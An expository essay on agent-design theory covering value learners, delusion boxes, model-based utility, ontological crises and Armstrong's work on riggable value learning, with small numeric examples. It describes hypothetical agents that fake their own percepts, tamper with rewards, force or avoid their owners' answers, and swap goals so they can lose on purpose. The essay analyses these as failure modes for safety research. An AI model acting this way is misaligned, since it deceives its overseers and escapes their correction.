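A designer may not be able to list all the options in advance, even for simple systems. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. Nobody had thought of the board's tracks as part of the design.

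A value learner does not start with one $U$. It has a set of candidate utility functions and a rule of evidence, $P(U \mid h)$, which gives the probability that each candidate is the right one in view of the history. It values a history at the average:

$$\bar U(h) = \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

$\bar U$ is also a function of the history, so a value learner is an O-maximizer with $\bar U$ as its utility function, and the inequality applies unchanged. But the designer writes down candidate utility functions and a rule for their probabilities instead of choosing one function. Suppose one candidate counts floors that are really clean, another counts clean pictures, and they differ only on the floor under the sheet. If the rule gives the second candidate a probability of $q$ in those histories, spreading the sheet scores $0.01 + 0.95q$, and the robot cleans as long as $q$ is below 0.77. A value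 learner can therefore clean even when the rule leaves considerable doubt between the two functions, while an O-maximizer given the wrong one spreads the sheet every time.

Dewey's abstract calls the conditions for value learners "in some ways less demanding" than those for the other designs. In the example, the designer no longer has to know which candidate is right, but the rule must still give sensible weights in the same unusual histories where a hand-written $U$ would fail. The candidates must also include an adequate one, since no evidence can raise the probability of a function that isn't on the list.

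The rule also determines which events count as evidence. *Value learners and wireheading* notes that a sandwich-delivery drone's utility function is updated as an abstract step in the calculation, not by a physical process the drone could tamper with. This rules out one way of wireheading. But if the rule treats the words "well done" as evidence whatever caused them, the drone may have a reason to get someone to say them.

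Training data don't remove the difficulty either. Soares retells a well-known machine-learning parable about a program trained to find tanks hidden in photographs of woods. The pictures with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one, so the program learned to detect brightness. It did well on held-back pictures from the same two days but failed on new ones. A training set of happy and suffering people could mislead a value learner in the same way if nobody thought to include happy-looking machines with a low rating. Soares would like the system to notice such gaps and ask about them, but a system that doesn't know which gaps matter might spend its first two weeks asking about irrelevant details such as wind patterns and differences in elevation.

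With a good rule, the agent's uncertainty protects it while it is still learning. *Goodhart's Curse* describes an AI whose designers defined human values with a formula about human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats people's behavior as evidence and stops when they shout "stop". Later it scans a brain in detail and resolves its uncertainty. If the formula was slightly wrong, the AI might conclude that it should feed people heroin, because that is what their brains "maximally want" under the definition. Shouting "stop" no longer works, because the AI already knows everything that the formula treats as relevant.

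## Deceived sensors and utility defined on a world model

The cleaning robot's history contains pictures of the floor, not the floor itself. If $U$ counts the cycles in which the camera shows a clean floor, the robot gets the highest possible score by putting a screen with a picture of a clean floor in front of the camera. Dewey answers that a proper $U$ would give the robot nothing for this, because the history also records that the robot put up the screen, so $U$ can ignore the pictures that follow.

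### When tampering doesn't pay

If $U$ gives each history its correct value, $\sum_w P(w \mid h)\,u(w)$, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_w P(w \mid h)\, u(w) = \sum_w P(w \mid a)\, u(w)$$

The right-hand side contains no percepts, so an action can raise its value only by making good outcomes more probable, which changing the pictures doesn't do.

Suppose cleaning works with probability 0.6 and a clean floor has utility 1. With the camera uncovered, 60 percent of the histories end with a clean picture and score 1, and the rest score 0, so cleaning has an expected utility of 0.6. If the robot cleans and then puts up the screen, every history ends with a clean picture, but the picture is no longer evidence about the floor, so each history scores 0.6. If it puts up the screen instead of cleaning, each history scores 0.

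The screen can even lower the robot's expected utility. Suppose the robot can clean a second time, which lowers its utility by 0.1 and again has a 60 percent chance of success. With a working camera, it cleans again only when it sees dirt, for an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.8. Behind the screen, its best plan is to clean again whether or not the floor needs it, for an expected utility of 0.84 − 0.1 = 0.74. The screen therefore lowers its expected utility by 0.06. If the robot had no decisions left to make, it would be indifferent to the screen.

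So Dewey's claim holds for a proper $U$, which must depend on the robot's actions as well as on the pictures, and whose probabilities $P(w \mid h)$ must match the ones the agent uses to predict histories. For example, a cupboard door might have a photograph of a spotless kitchen on the inside. The robot has learned that opening the door puts the photograph in front of the camera, but the designer doesn't know about the door and wrote a $U$ that treats any clean picture as 95 percent reliable. Opening the door then scores 0.95, more than the 0.8 for actually cleaning the kitchen. The history contains evidence of the tampering, but $U$ doesn't use it. By the error condition from the previous section, the designer has to get $U$ roughly right for every such door that the robot could find.

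Peter de Blanc had already questioned whether utility should depend on perceptions at all in *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009). He points out that an agent imagines several possible futures before it acts, and can judge them by anything they contain, such as how many people have ice cream, not only by what it would experience in them. A commenter illustrates this with two pills. Pill A cures your dying friend but leaves you convinced for life that the friend is dead. Pill B lets the friend die, but you will hallucinate pleasant conversations with them and never know. Most people would presumably choose pill A.

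Another commenter noticed in 2011 that Dewey's paper used a perception-based utility function, although de Blanc had advised Dewey, and wondered whether either of them still thought this was a good or bad idea. A different comment argues that perception-based and world-based utility functions differ less than they seem to. An agent has access only to its perceptions and internal state, so any world-based utility function it can calculate is also a function of those. This is right as long as the record includes the agent's own actions. A history in which you gave your friend pill A and then grieved for years has a high value, because the record shows what caused the grief. An agent whose $U$ used only the experiences would choose pill B.

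### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents that can control their own inputs. Part of every action is a program $d$ that runs in a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent. If the world sends the percept $e'$, the agent receives $d(e')$. At first $d$ leaves the percepts unchanged, but the agent can replace it in any cycle. The delusion box represents any shortcut in the agent's surroundings, such as the screen, that lets the agent control its inputs.

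They compare four agents that plan in the same way as AIXI but value different things. In the table, $P$ is the probability the agent assigns to a delusion box existing, and $\rho(h)$ is the prior weight of a history $h$, for which AIXI uses $\xi$.

| Agent | What it values | When it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each cycle | No later than when $P > 1/(2-\bar r)$ |
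| Goal-seeking | Percepts that satisfy a goal, as soon as possible | No later than when $P > 2^{\,n-l}$ |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next percept | Once environments with a box have most of the weight |
| Knowledge-seeking | A low $\rho(h)$ at one distant time | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to send the maximum reward of 1, which is worth at least $P$ per cycle. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward it would earn without using the box. Even if honest work earned a full 1 per cycle in every world without a box, avoiding the box would be worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. Using the box is therefore better whenever

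$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad \text{which means} \quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If the robot receives a reward of 0.6 per cycle, it uses the box once $P$ exceeds 0.71. If it receives 0.99, the threshold is 0.990. It may well switch at a lower $P$, because the bound assumes a generous reward for honest work. If honest work yields 0.6 whether or not there is a box, the threshold is 0.6, as for the robot that considered seizing its owner's button.

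For the goal-seeking agent, each cycle of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest sequence of percepts that satisfies the goal, and $l$ the number of cycles needed to reach the goal without the box. Faking the percepts is worth about $P \times 2^{-n}$, and reaching the goal without the box is worth at most $2^{-l}$. If three pictures are enough to satisfy the goal but cleaning takes ten cycles, the agent uses the box when $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, a little under 1 percent. If reaching the goal without the box is as fast as faking the percepts, the box offers no advantage.

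The prediction-seeking agent does best when its observations are easy to predict. A predictor makes about $-\log_2 \rho$ errors before it settles on a hypothesis of weight $\rho$. If all the environments with a delusion box have a total weight of $2^{-20}$ and the true environment has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the agent makes roughly 20 errors before it learns that there is a box, but up to 1,000 before it learns the true environment. It can avoid most of those errors by programming the box to output only zeros and then predicting zeros.

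These agents lose touch with the world to different degrees. The reward-seeking agent can replace only the reward and leave the rest of the percept intact, so it still sees what is happening. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the percepts themselves, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau find this closer to human drug use than the reward-seeker's behavior is, since the reward-seeker can still reason and take in information.

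The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite aim to the prediction-seeker and tries to make $\rho(h)$ as small as possible, by making observations that rule out as many environments as it can. With the same weights as before, watching the output of its own program in the box can't bring $\rho(h)$ below about $2^{-20}$, because every environment with a box predicts that output. Observing the world behind the box can bring $\rho(h)$ down towards $2^{-1000}$. The agent therefore has a reason to observe the world without the box, although it may still use the box now and then.

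All of these results are informal. Ring and Orseau present them as "statements" and "arguments", and Hibbard remarks that the arguments look like proofs but are not complete ones. The results assume that the agent has explored enough to be as sure of the box as the argument requires. AIXI may never explore that much, and with a dogmatic prior it could avoid the box forever. The statement about the knowledge-seeker applies to a version that knows the true environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect the learning version to behave similarly. The comparison of values for the reward-seeker is still convincing, because it requires only a reliable box and an agent that believes in it.

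A knowledge-seeking agent is also not much use for practical tasks such as cleaning. Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialized, and that designers need a way to avoid self-delusion that works for many tasks. In a world with real randomness, the agent may not seek what people would call knowledge, because each toss of a fair coin halves $\rho(h)$ just as an experiment that distinguishes two equally likely theories does.

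Ring and Orseau's results are consistent with Dewey's claim. Their goal-seeking agent is an O-maximizer whose $U$ ignores the agent's actions. The program in the box is part of the action, so it appears in the history, and a different $U$ could assign no value to the percepts the program produced. But the agent doesn't know at first that part of its action goes to a box, and a designer may not know either. Someone has to infer this from how the percepts depend on the actions, which requires a model of the environment.

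### Hibbard's model-based utility

Hibbard's 2012 paper makes this inference part of the utility function. The calculation begins with a history $h$ and has three steps.

The agent first finds the most probable model of its environment. A model here is a program that may include random choices, and the best one combines a good fit with a short length:

$$\hat q = \arg\max_q\; P(h \mid q)\; 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

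In a small example of Hibbard's, the percepts are 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a program that tosses a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the fair-coin program is 5 bits shorter, it is about 31 times as probable as the biased program after these three percepts. After 30 percepts, 24 of them 1s, the biased program is about 10 times as probable as the fair-coin program.

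The next step is to calculate what the model implies about things the agent can't see. The model has hidden states, such as whether there is dirt under the rug, and each possible sequence $z$ of hidden states has a probability $P(z \mid h, \hat q)$. Finally, the designer's utility function $u$ applies to these states, and the value of the history is the average:

$$U(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, \hat q)\; u(h, z)$$

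Hibbard illustrates the method with two artificial worlds made of true-or-false variables. In one, the main variable works like a switch that keeps its position for four cycles and then moves to a random one. A lamp normally shows the switch's position, but the agent can use a delusion box to set the lamp. In each cycle the agent guesses the switch's next position, and a correct guess is worth 1.

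The agent has to discover that the switch and the lamp are separate, so it first spends a training period learning a model. If the agent sets the lamp for a cycle or two and then stops, the lamp always returns to its earlier position. The lamp can't have stored that position, so the model needs another variable for the switch.

After training, the agent can predict the switch with certainty in three cycles out of four and has a 50 percent chance in the fourth. Its average utility is

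$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875$$

If it keeps the box on permanently, it loses track of the switch and gets only 0.5. With a utility function that compared the guess with the lamp, it could set the lamp to match its guess every time:

| What the guess has to match | Box off | Box always on |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp, as the agent sees it | 0.875 | 1 |
| The switch, in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

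The model-based agent therefore won't leave the box on permanently. But it needs to look at the lamp only once after each change, so its utility is the same whether or not it uses the box in the other three cycles. It has a reason to avoid the box only when it needs the information, like the robot that still had to decide whether to clean again.

In Hibbard's other world, the agent has to match a variable that it never observes directly. The world follows a regular pattern, which has a 1 percent chance of breaking in each cycle. An agent that blinds itself can keep predicting from memory for a while, but after 50 cycles the chance that the pattern has held throughout is only about 60 percent. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need its sensors and so would have no incentive to protect them. A robot in a real house, though, will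 nearly always have something left to learn. These are only two examples, and Hibbard doesn't prove that model-based agents in general avoid deluding themselves.

### Why the model-based agent is still an O-maximizer

Hibbard's $U$ is a function of the history, although it seems to be about the world. The history determines which model is most probable, the model and the history determine the probabilities of the hidden states, and those probabilities determine the average. (The discounted sum of Hibbard's utilities for each moment is also a function of the whole history.) So the agent is an O-maximizer, and Hibbard's formula is one way to construct the $U$ that Dewey asks for. It has the same form as the correct value $\sum_w P(w \mid h)\,u(w)$, except that a learned model replaces the probabilities that the designer would otherwise have to write down.

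The agent can calculate such a $U$ in finite time if its models have finitely many states and it accepts a good model that may not be the best. No known algorithm finds the most probable program in general.

Using a single model also discards the agent's uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to a model in which the floor under the rug is clean and 0.4 to a model in which it is dirty, and dirt reduces the day's utility from 1 to 0.2. If the robot leaves the rug alone, the most probable model is the one with the clean floor, so $U$ is 1. If it lifts the rug, its expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. A robot that predicts with both models but evaluates with only the most probable one therefore has a reason not to look. Hibbard also allows the agent to predict with the single model, in which case the robot is certain that the floor is clean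 and sees no benefit in lifting the rug. If the robot instead averages utility over both models, leaving the rug alone also gives 0.68, and the chance to clean up any dirt it finds makes looking worthwhile.

A more basic difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes that the designer write specifications and the agent later search its model for parts that match them. For example, a designer could describe John Smith by name, address and photographs, and define utility by whether he is healthy. Hibbard assumes that some algorithm will do the matching, and accepts that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning. A specification could also match several things. The approach therefore requires some prior knowledge of the environment, which Hibbard thinks designers will have for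 agents that act in the physical world.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares the method to how people avoid addiction. Hibbard avoids methamphetamine because a model of the world predicts that it would destroy any concern for health and family, which matter to Hibbard now. Hibbard concedes that such an agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one would cause simpler failures than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may be shot.

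This understates one kind of failure. The pistol holder's model makes false predictions, which experience can correct, at least when the mistake is less deadly. But a robot's model can predict every percept correctly while the specification matches the wrong part of it. If the designer specifies "clean floor" with a set of photographs, the best match in the model may be the variable for whatever is in front of the lens. The robot would then put up the screen even though it knows that it is a screen.

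### Utility inside each program

In 2012 Alex Mennen proposed a variant of AIXI that doesn't have to choose a single model. It scores each policy by AIXI's weighted sum over the programs that fit the history, but replaces the reward with a utility function that takes the program itself as input:

$$\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\; U(q,\, a_{1:m})$$

Here $a_{1:m}$ are the actions that the policy would take if $q$ were the true environment. A program and a sequence of actions determine everything that happens in the program's world, including what the agent never perceives. $U$ can therefore give different scores to two programs that output the same camera images, one with dirt under the rug and one without. Putting a screen in front of the camera changes the images but not the floor in the program's world, so it doesn't raise the utility if $U$ evaluates the floor.

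Mennen's agent is also equivalent to an O-maximizer. The O-maximizer's utility for a complete history is the average of $U(q, a_{1:m})$ over all programs that reproduce the history, weighted by $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Wyeth and Hutter write that their general class of utility functions covers the proposals of Mennen, Hibbard and Orseau. Calculating the average requires dividing by the total weight of the programs that reproduce the history, which no program can compute exactly. The utility function on histories may therefore not be lower semicomputable, even if $U$ is easy to compute for each program. Wyeth and Hutter's result about approximating worst-case values requires a lower semicomputable utility function.

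The formula solves the screen problem only if someone can supply $U$, which now takes an arbitrary program as input. A program consists of instructions and memory contents, with no labels for floors and rugs. One program might represent a house as a list of rooms, and another as a huge number of particles. $U$ has to identify the floor in both, and in every other program that could produce the robot's percepts. Mennen's variant therefore assumes that the designer can evaluate every possible description of the world.

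Some programs may not contain a floor at all. As critics object, the agent keeps them only because they predict percepts. Suppose the robot that posts medicine is waiting for a message about the patient. One program simulates the patient and the disease. Another contains only a rule that a good message follows with probability 0.8 if the robot posted the medicine, and 0.3 if it didn't. If these probabilities are correct, both programs predict the robot's percepts equally well, so no message will change their relative weights. If the simulation is 500 bits longer, its weight stays at $2^{-500}$ times that of the rule.

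Suppose $U$ counts recovered patients and the count is zero in the shorter program, whatever the robot does. Then posting the medicine has an expected utility of at most about $2^{-500}$, and the robot won't do it if the trip to the post office lowers utility even slightly. The robot predicts the messages as well as anyone could but doesn't help the patient. An ordinary O-maximizer with a cruder $U$ that rewarded good messages would at least post the medicine, although it might also forge the message.

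Mennen's proposal works better if AIXI's assumptions about the world are true. If the whole universe runs on a short program, the same laws that produce the robot's percepts also produce the patient. A program that left the patient out would need extra instructions and might be longer. But a real universe would also contain the agent, so the mixture may contain only approximations of that universe, and those need not include the patient.

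### Translating a utility function into a new model

A robot's model can also change while the robot is working. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls the resulting problem an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model. In one example, an agent knows only classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the motion of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear among the basic elements. The utility function now refers to something the new model doesn't contain.

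De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal depends only on percepts, which stay the same when the model changes. An O-maximizer whose $U$ doesn't refer to a model also avoids it. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the changes an agent makes in the world, and percepts are only a proxy for these.

The alternative is to translate the old utility function to the new model. If $u$ assigns utilities to the states of the old model, and $\varphi$ maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one, then each new state $s$ has utility $u(\varphi(s))$. The map can be uncertain, so that a new state corresponds to several old ones with different probabilities. Its utility is then the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

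De Blanc works this out for models with finitely many hidden states. The method looks for two maps, $\varphi$ from new to old and $\varphi^{-1}$ from old to new, that let each model simulate the other. For each action $x$, let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ contain the probabilities of moving between states in the old and the new model. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of the action there and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model does:

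$$\varphi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \varphi \approx T_1^x$$

The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will perceive. De Blanc's program adjusts both maps in small steps to reduce the total mismatch, which it measures with a standard distance between probability distributions.

The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table below shows the best map found in ten runs from random starting points. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to another goal, standing at the second location from the left.

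| New location | Corresponding old location | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the second location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc says that mapping a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but the middle location of the new corridor returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28. The right end is preserved so well partly because the agent can see when it is there, so both models have to represent it.

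Goals about things the robot doesn't observe are harder. The method uses only the structure of the two models and deliberately ignores the names of states. If the robot never lifts the rug, the states with and without dirt under it lead to the same percepts and respond to actions in the same way. A map that swaps the two states fits just as well as the correct one, so the robot could end up preferring dirt.

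De Blanc presents the method as a first step. It is ad hoc, takes too much computation for large models, and doesn't cover new sensors or continuous quantities. In the larger plan, a programmer would define utilities on one understandable model, and a general procedure would translate them to all the others before anyone turned the agent on. This would also help with Mennen's variant, because the procedure would supply $U(q, a_{1:m})$ for every program that contained something to translate the utilities to.

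### Which parts of a model can be translated

*Natural Latents* (2025) asks when a hidden variable in one model is certain to have a counterpart in another. Take two cameras, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that photograph the same floor. The paper's conditions require that each picture on its own determines the variable $\Lambda$, and that nothing else connects the pictures once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2), \qquad X_1 \text{ and } X_2 \text{ independent given } \Lambda$$

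If both pictures show whether the floor is clean and otherwise differ only by independent noise, "clean or dirty" meets the conditions. If both pictures also show how bright the room is, $\Lambda$ has to include the brightness. The paper calls such a variable a natural latent, and derives the conditions from what would guarantee a translation between models.

Exact natural latents often don't exist, and in practice the interesting cases meet the conditions only approximately. For example, if one camera can't quite distinguish a clean floor from a slightly dusty one, its picture no longer determines $\Lambda$. Using natural latents still goes further than de Blanc's method in one respect, because it identifies which variables can be translated safely instead of looking for the best available map for all of them.

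For the robot, the result helps only with floors in plain view. No picture shows the dirt under the rug, so the dirt can't be a natural latent of the pictures. If the robot puts copies of the same photograph in front of both cameras, the content of the photograph meets the conditions just as the floor did before. A designer may therefore choose the wrong variable even when they know it will survive a change of model.

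Tests of the agent's behavior could help detect this. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a theorem about agents that perform well in many altered versions of their environment, including ones where a variable is fixed or flipped, or where some of the agent's observations are hidden. If the agent's expected utility is always within $\delta$ of the best possible, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the part of the environment that matters for utility. The error in this model is at most a function of $\delta$ that is zero when $\delta$ is zero. The theorem covers almost all environments of a certain kind, subject to some regularity conditions.

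The idea behind it is that a tester can infer a robot's beliefs from its choices when the utilities are known. If scrubbing under the rug is worth 1 when there is dirt and 0 when there isn't, and sorting laundry is worth 0.3 either way, a robot that prefers to scrub must give the dirt a probability of at least 0.3. With enough such choices, the tester can reconstruct the robot's beliefs about everything that affects utility.

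This partly answers the worry about programs that predict percepts and leave out the patient. A robot with such a model could do well as long as the usual link between parcels and messages held. But if testers changed the patient's condition, or cut the link between the patient and the message, it would choose badly in at least some of the tests. A robot that did well in all of them would need to represent the patient in some form. The theorem doesn't show how to build such a robot. The testers also have to score it by the patient's actual health, so they need a way to check this that doesn't depend on the robot's sensors.

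## Learning the utility function from experience

A designer who can't write down the right utility function may still know what would count as evidence about it, such as an owner's answer to a question. Dewey's value learner works from this kind of evidence. It chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a} \sum_h P_1(h \mid h_{<k}\,a) \sum_U U(h)\, P_2(U \mid h)$$

$P_1$ forecasts complete histories, as in an O-maximizer, and $P_2$ assigns a probability to each candidate utility function based on the evidence in a history. For a household robot, the candidates might include one function that counts clean floors and another that counts finished repairs. $P_2$ might then put nearly all the probability on whichever function matches what the owner asks for.

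The agent can correct $P_1$ from experience by checking whether its forecasts come true. It has no similar check on $P_2$, because a percept is evidence about the right utility function only if $P_2$ treats it as evidence.

### Which beliefs score a future

The formula scores each future with $P_2(U \mid h)$, the beliefs that the whole history would justify, rather than the agent's present beliefs. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows why with a deliberately absurd example. An agent gives probability 1/2 to each of two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also first ask which function is right, and it will believe the answer.

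| Beliefs that score the future | Ask first | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Present beliefs | 1 | 1.5 |
| Beliefs the future would justify | 2 | 1.5 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake a cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half. If it judges these outcomes by its present beliefs, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than 1.5, so it refuses to ask. If it judges each outcome by the beliefs it would have after the answer, the cake is worth 1 and the deaths 3. The average is then 2, so it asks. *Value learners and wireheading* likewise concludes that a sandwich-delivery drone has to judge an action by the utility function it will have afterwards.

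Dewey's formula avoids the mistake when the answer appears in the history. Armstrong objects that it still doesn't distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent. An agent that judges its future by its future beliefs also has a reason to care what those beliefs will be.

### Choosing what to believe

In a footnote, Dewey argues that an agent can't purposefully shift the probability of a utility function if its probabilities obey the axioms of probability theory. The axioms do impose a constraint. For each action,

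$$\sum_h P(h \mid a)\, P(U \mid h) = P(U \mid a)$$

The agent's possible later probabilities for $U$ after an action $a$ must therefore average out to $P(U \mid a)$. But the axioms don't make $P(U \mid a)$ the same for every action. They allow for cases where you can raise a probability by acting, as when you open a window and make it more likely to be open, and for cases where you can't expect to, as when you check whether the street is wet to find out if it rained last night. Dewey's footnote is right only if the designer adds the assumption that $P(U \mid a) = P(U)$ for every action. The agent can then learn about the right utility function, but can't expect to make $U more probable by choosing one action over another.

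A robot considers two utility functions equally likely to be the right one. It can achieve a utility of 0.4 under the first or 1 under the second, but pursuing either one yields 0 under the other. The robot can ask its owner which function is right, or it can force the owner to say "second".

| What the robot does | Average probability of the second function afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Asks honestly, then serves the function named | 0.5 | 0.7 |
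| Forces "second"; $P_2$ accepts forced answers | 1 | 1 |
| Forces "second"; $P_2$ ignores forced answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Asking is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. Under the lax rule, forcing the answer is worth more, and the rule breaks no axiom of probability. Under the strict rule, the robot still doesn't know which function is right after forcing the answer. Its best option is then to serve only the second function, which is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This is less than 0.7, so the robot asks.

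As in the example with the sheet, the rule doesn't have to be perfect. The robot still asks as long as a forced "second" leaves the second function's probability below 0.7. Recognizing every form of pressure is harder. Armstrong's list includes leading questions, ambiguous wording, choosing whom to ask, asking when people are tired, bribes, threats and taking over the communication channel.

An agent may also avoid an honest answer. Suppose the robot can predict that the owner will say "first", but $P_2$ counts only answers the owner has actually given. Asking is then worth 0.4. If the robot stays silent, the probabilities remain at one half each and serving the second function is worth 0.5, so it doesn't ask.

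Armstrong's condition against both kinds of behavior, "conservation of expected ethics", is that no action may change the expected probability of any utility function. If an agent meets this condition and knows what it would be told about its utility function, it already believes what it would be told.

Armstrong then shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, cakes or deaths, and will learn which is the easy one before it acts. Without further information, it makes three of the easy one, for an expected utility of 1.5. Now a reliable source is about to tell it that the right one is the hard one. After hearing this, it could get only 1, so it avoids the source. Yet the condition holds, because cakes and deaths each keep an expected probability of one half. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition to cover every fact $f$:

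$$E\big[P(U \mid f, a)\big] = P(U \mid f)$$

This removes the incentive to avoid the source, but Armstrong doesn't know how to design an agent that satisfies it and suspects it may be too strong to be useful.

### Learning processes that the agent can't rig

Five years later, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues turned these ideas into two definitions in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). Their "reward functions" assign numbers to complete histories, so they are utility functions in Dewey's sense.

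A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment $\mu$ alone determines how probable each utility function is, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

$$P_2(U \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(U \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

A process is unriggable if the agent can't change what it will learn on average. After any history, the average utility function that the agent expects to end up with,

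$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_{<k}, \pi) \sum_U P_2(U \mid h)\, U,$$

has to be the same for every policy $\pi$.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker function, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor function.

| What the child believes about the parents | The learning process |
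|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the second case, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the average doesn't depend on whom it asks. But if the mother would in fact say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent, rather than any fact about the environment, decides the career.

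An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable process that is influenceable can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent should want its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals but not the sides, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal has probability 1/2 whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

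A riggable process can even lead the child to take an action that both utility functions rank lower. Suppose that asking the mother lowers utility by 1 under both functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice with certainty, and that every riggable process would lead to one after a suitable relabelling of its utility functions.

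Their remaining theorem is a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, that gives the agent the same average utility function after every history and so leads to the same behavior. Even the chess agent that swaps its goals has such a counterpart, so uninfluenceability doesn't guarantee that an agent learns anything sensible. The designer also has to connect the right facts about the environment to the right utility functions.

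### Counterfactual answers

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, if we tell an agent to maximize whatever goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. If we instead tell it to maximize the goal that someone would have written had we never turned the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. In general, the designer picks a harmless default policy, and the agent pursues the utility function it would have learned by following that policy.

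One experiment tested this in a small grid world. Money worth 10 to a banker lies one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lies one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step costs 0.1. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The standard agent learns only from the first answer it actually hears.

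| What the parents would say | Counterfactual agent's reward | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's reward by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Independent, even odds | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| They agree, even odds | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second row, the standard agent avoids both parents because an answer would commit it to being a doctor. In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer.

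The remedy requires a lot of work in advance, because someone has to define "asking" and "mother" in terms the agent can apply. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to rule out rigging gives up the ability to fix mistakes later.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares the counterfactual method with direct learning, where the agent treats the intended utility function as an unknown fact and everything people tell it as evidence. Direct learning is very sensitive to the rule linking the evidence to that function. The agent never observes the intended function, so it can't learn this rule from data. A common assumption is that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but this doesn't describe data that the agent has tampered with.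 The counterfactual method avoids the problem if the agent can learn how people would have responded to the default policy. But the agent may then ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made under that policy.

Neither method stops an agent from seeking more information, which can itself lead to harm. If the household robot gets 0.5 instead of 0.7 when it is unsure, it might interrogate an owner who doesn't want to answer. That wouldn't count as rigging, since the interrogation favors neither utility function.

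### Reward as evidence

Rewards can also provide evidence about the right utility function. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study an agent that infers a person's utility function $u$ from the rewards the person sends. If the person looks at state $s$, the reward is $u(s)$, so a reward of 1 rules out every function that gives $s$ a value other than 1.

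Surprisingly, this alone makes no difference. Let $C(u \mid s, r)$ be the probability of $u$ after the agent sees reward $r$ in state $s$. All the functions that remain possible give $s$ a utility of exactly $r$, so

$$\sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s) = r$$

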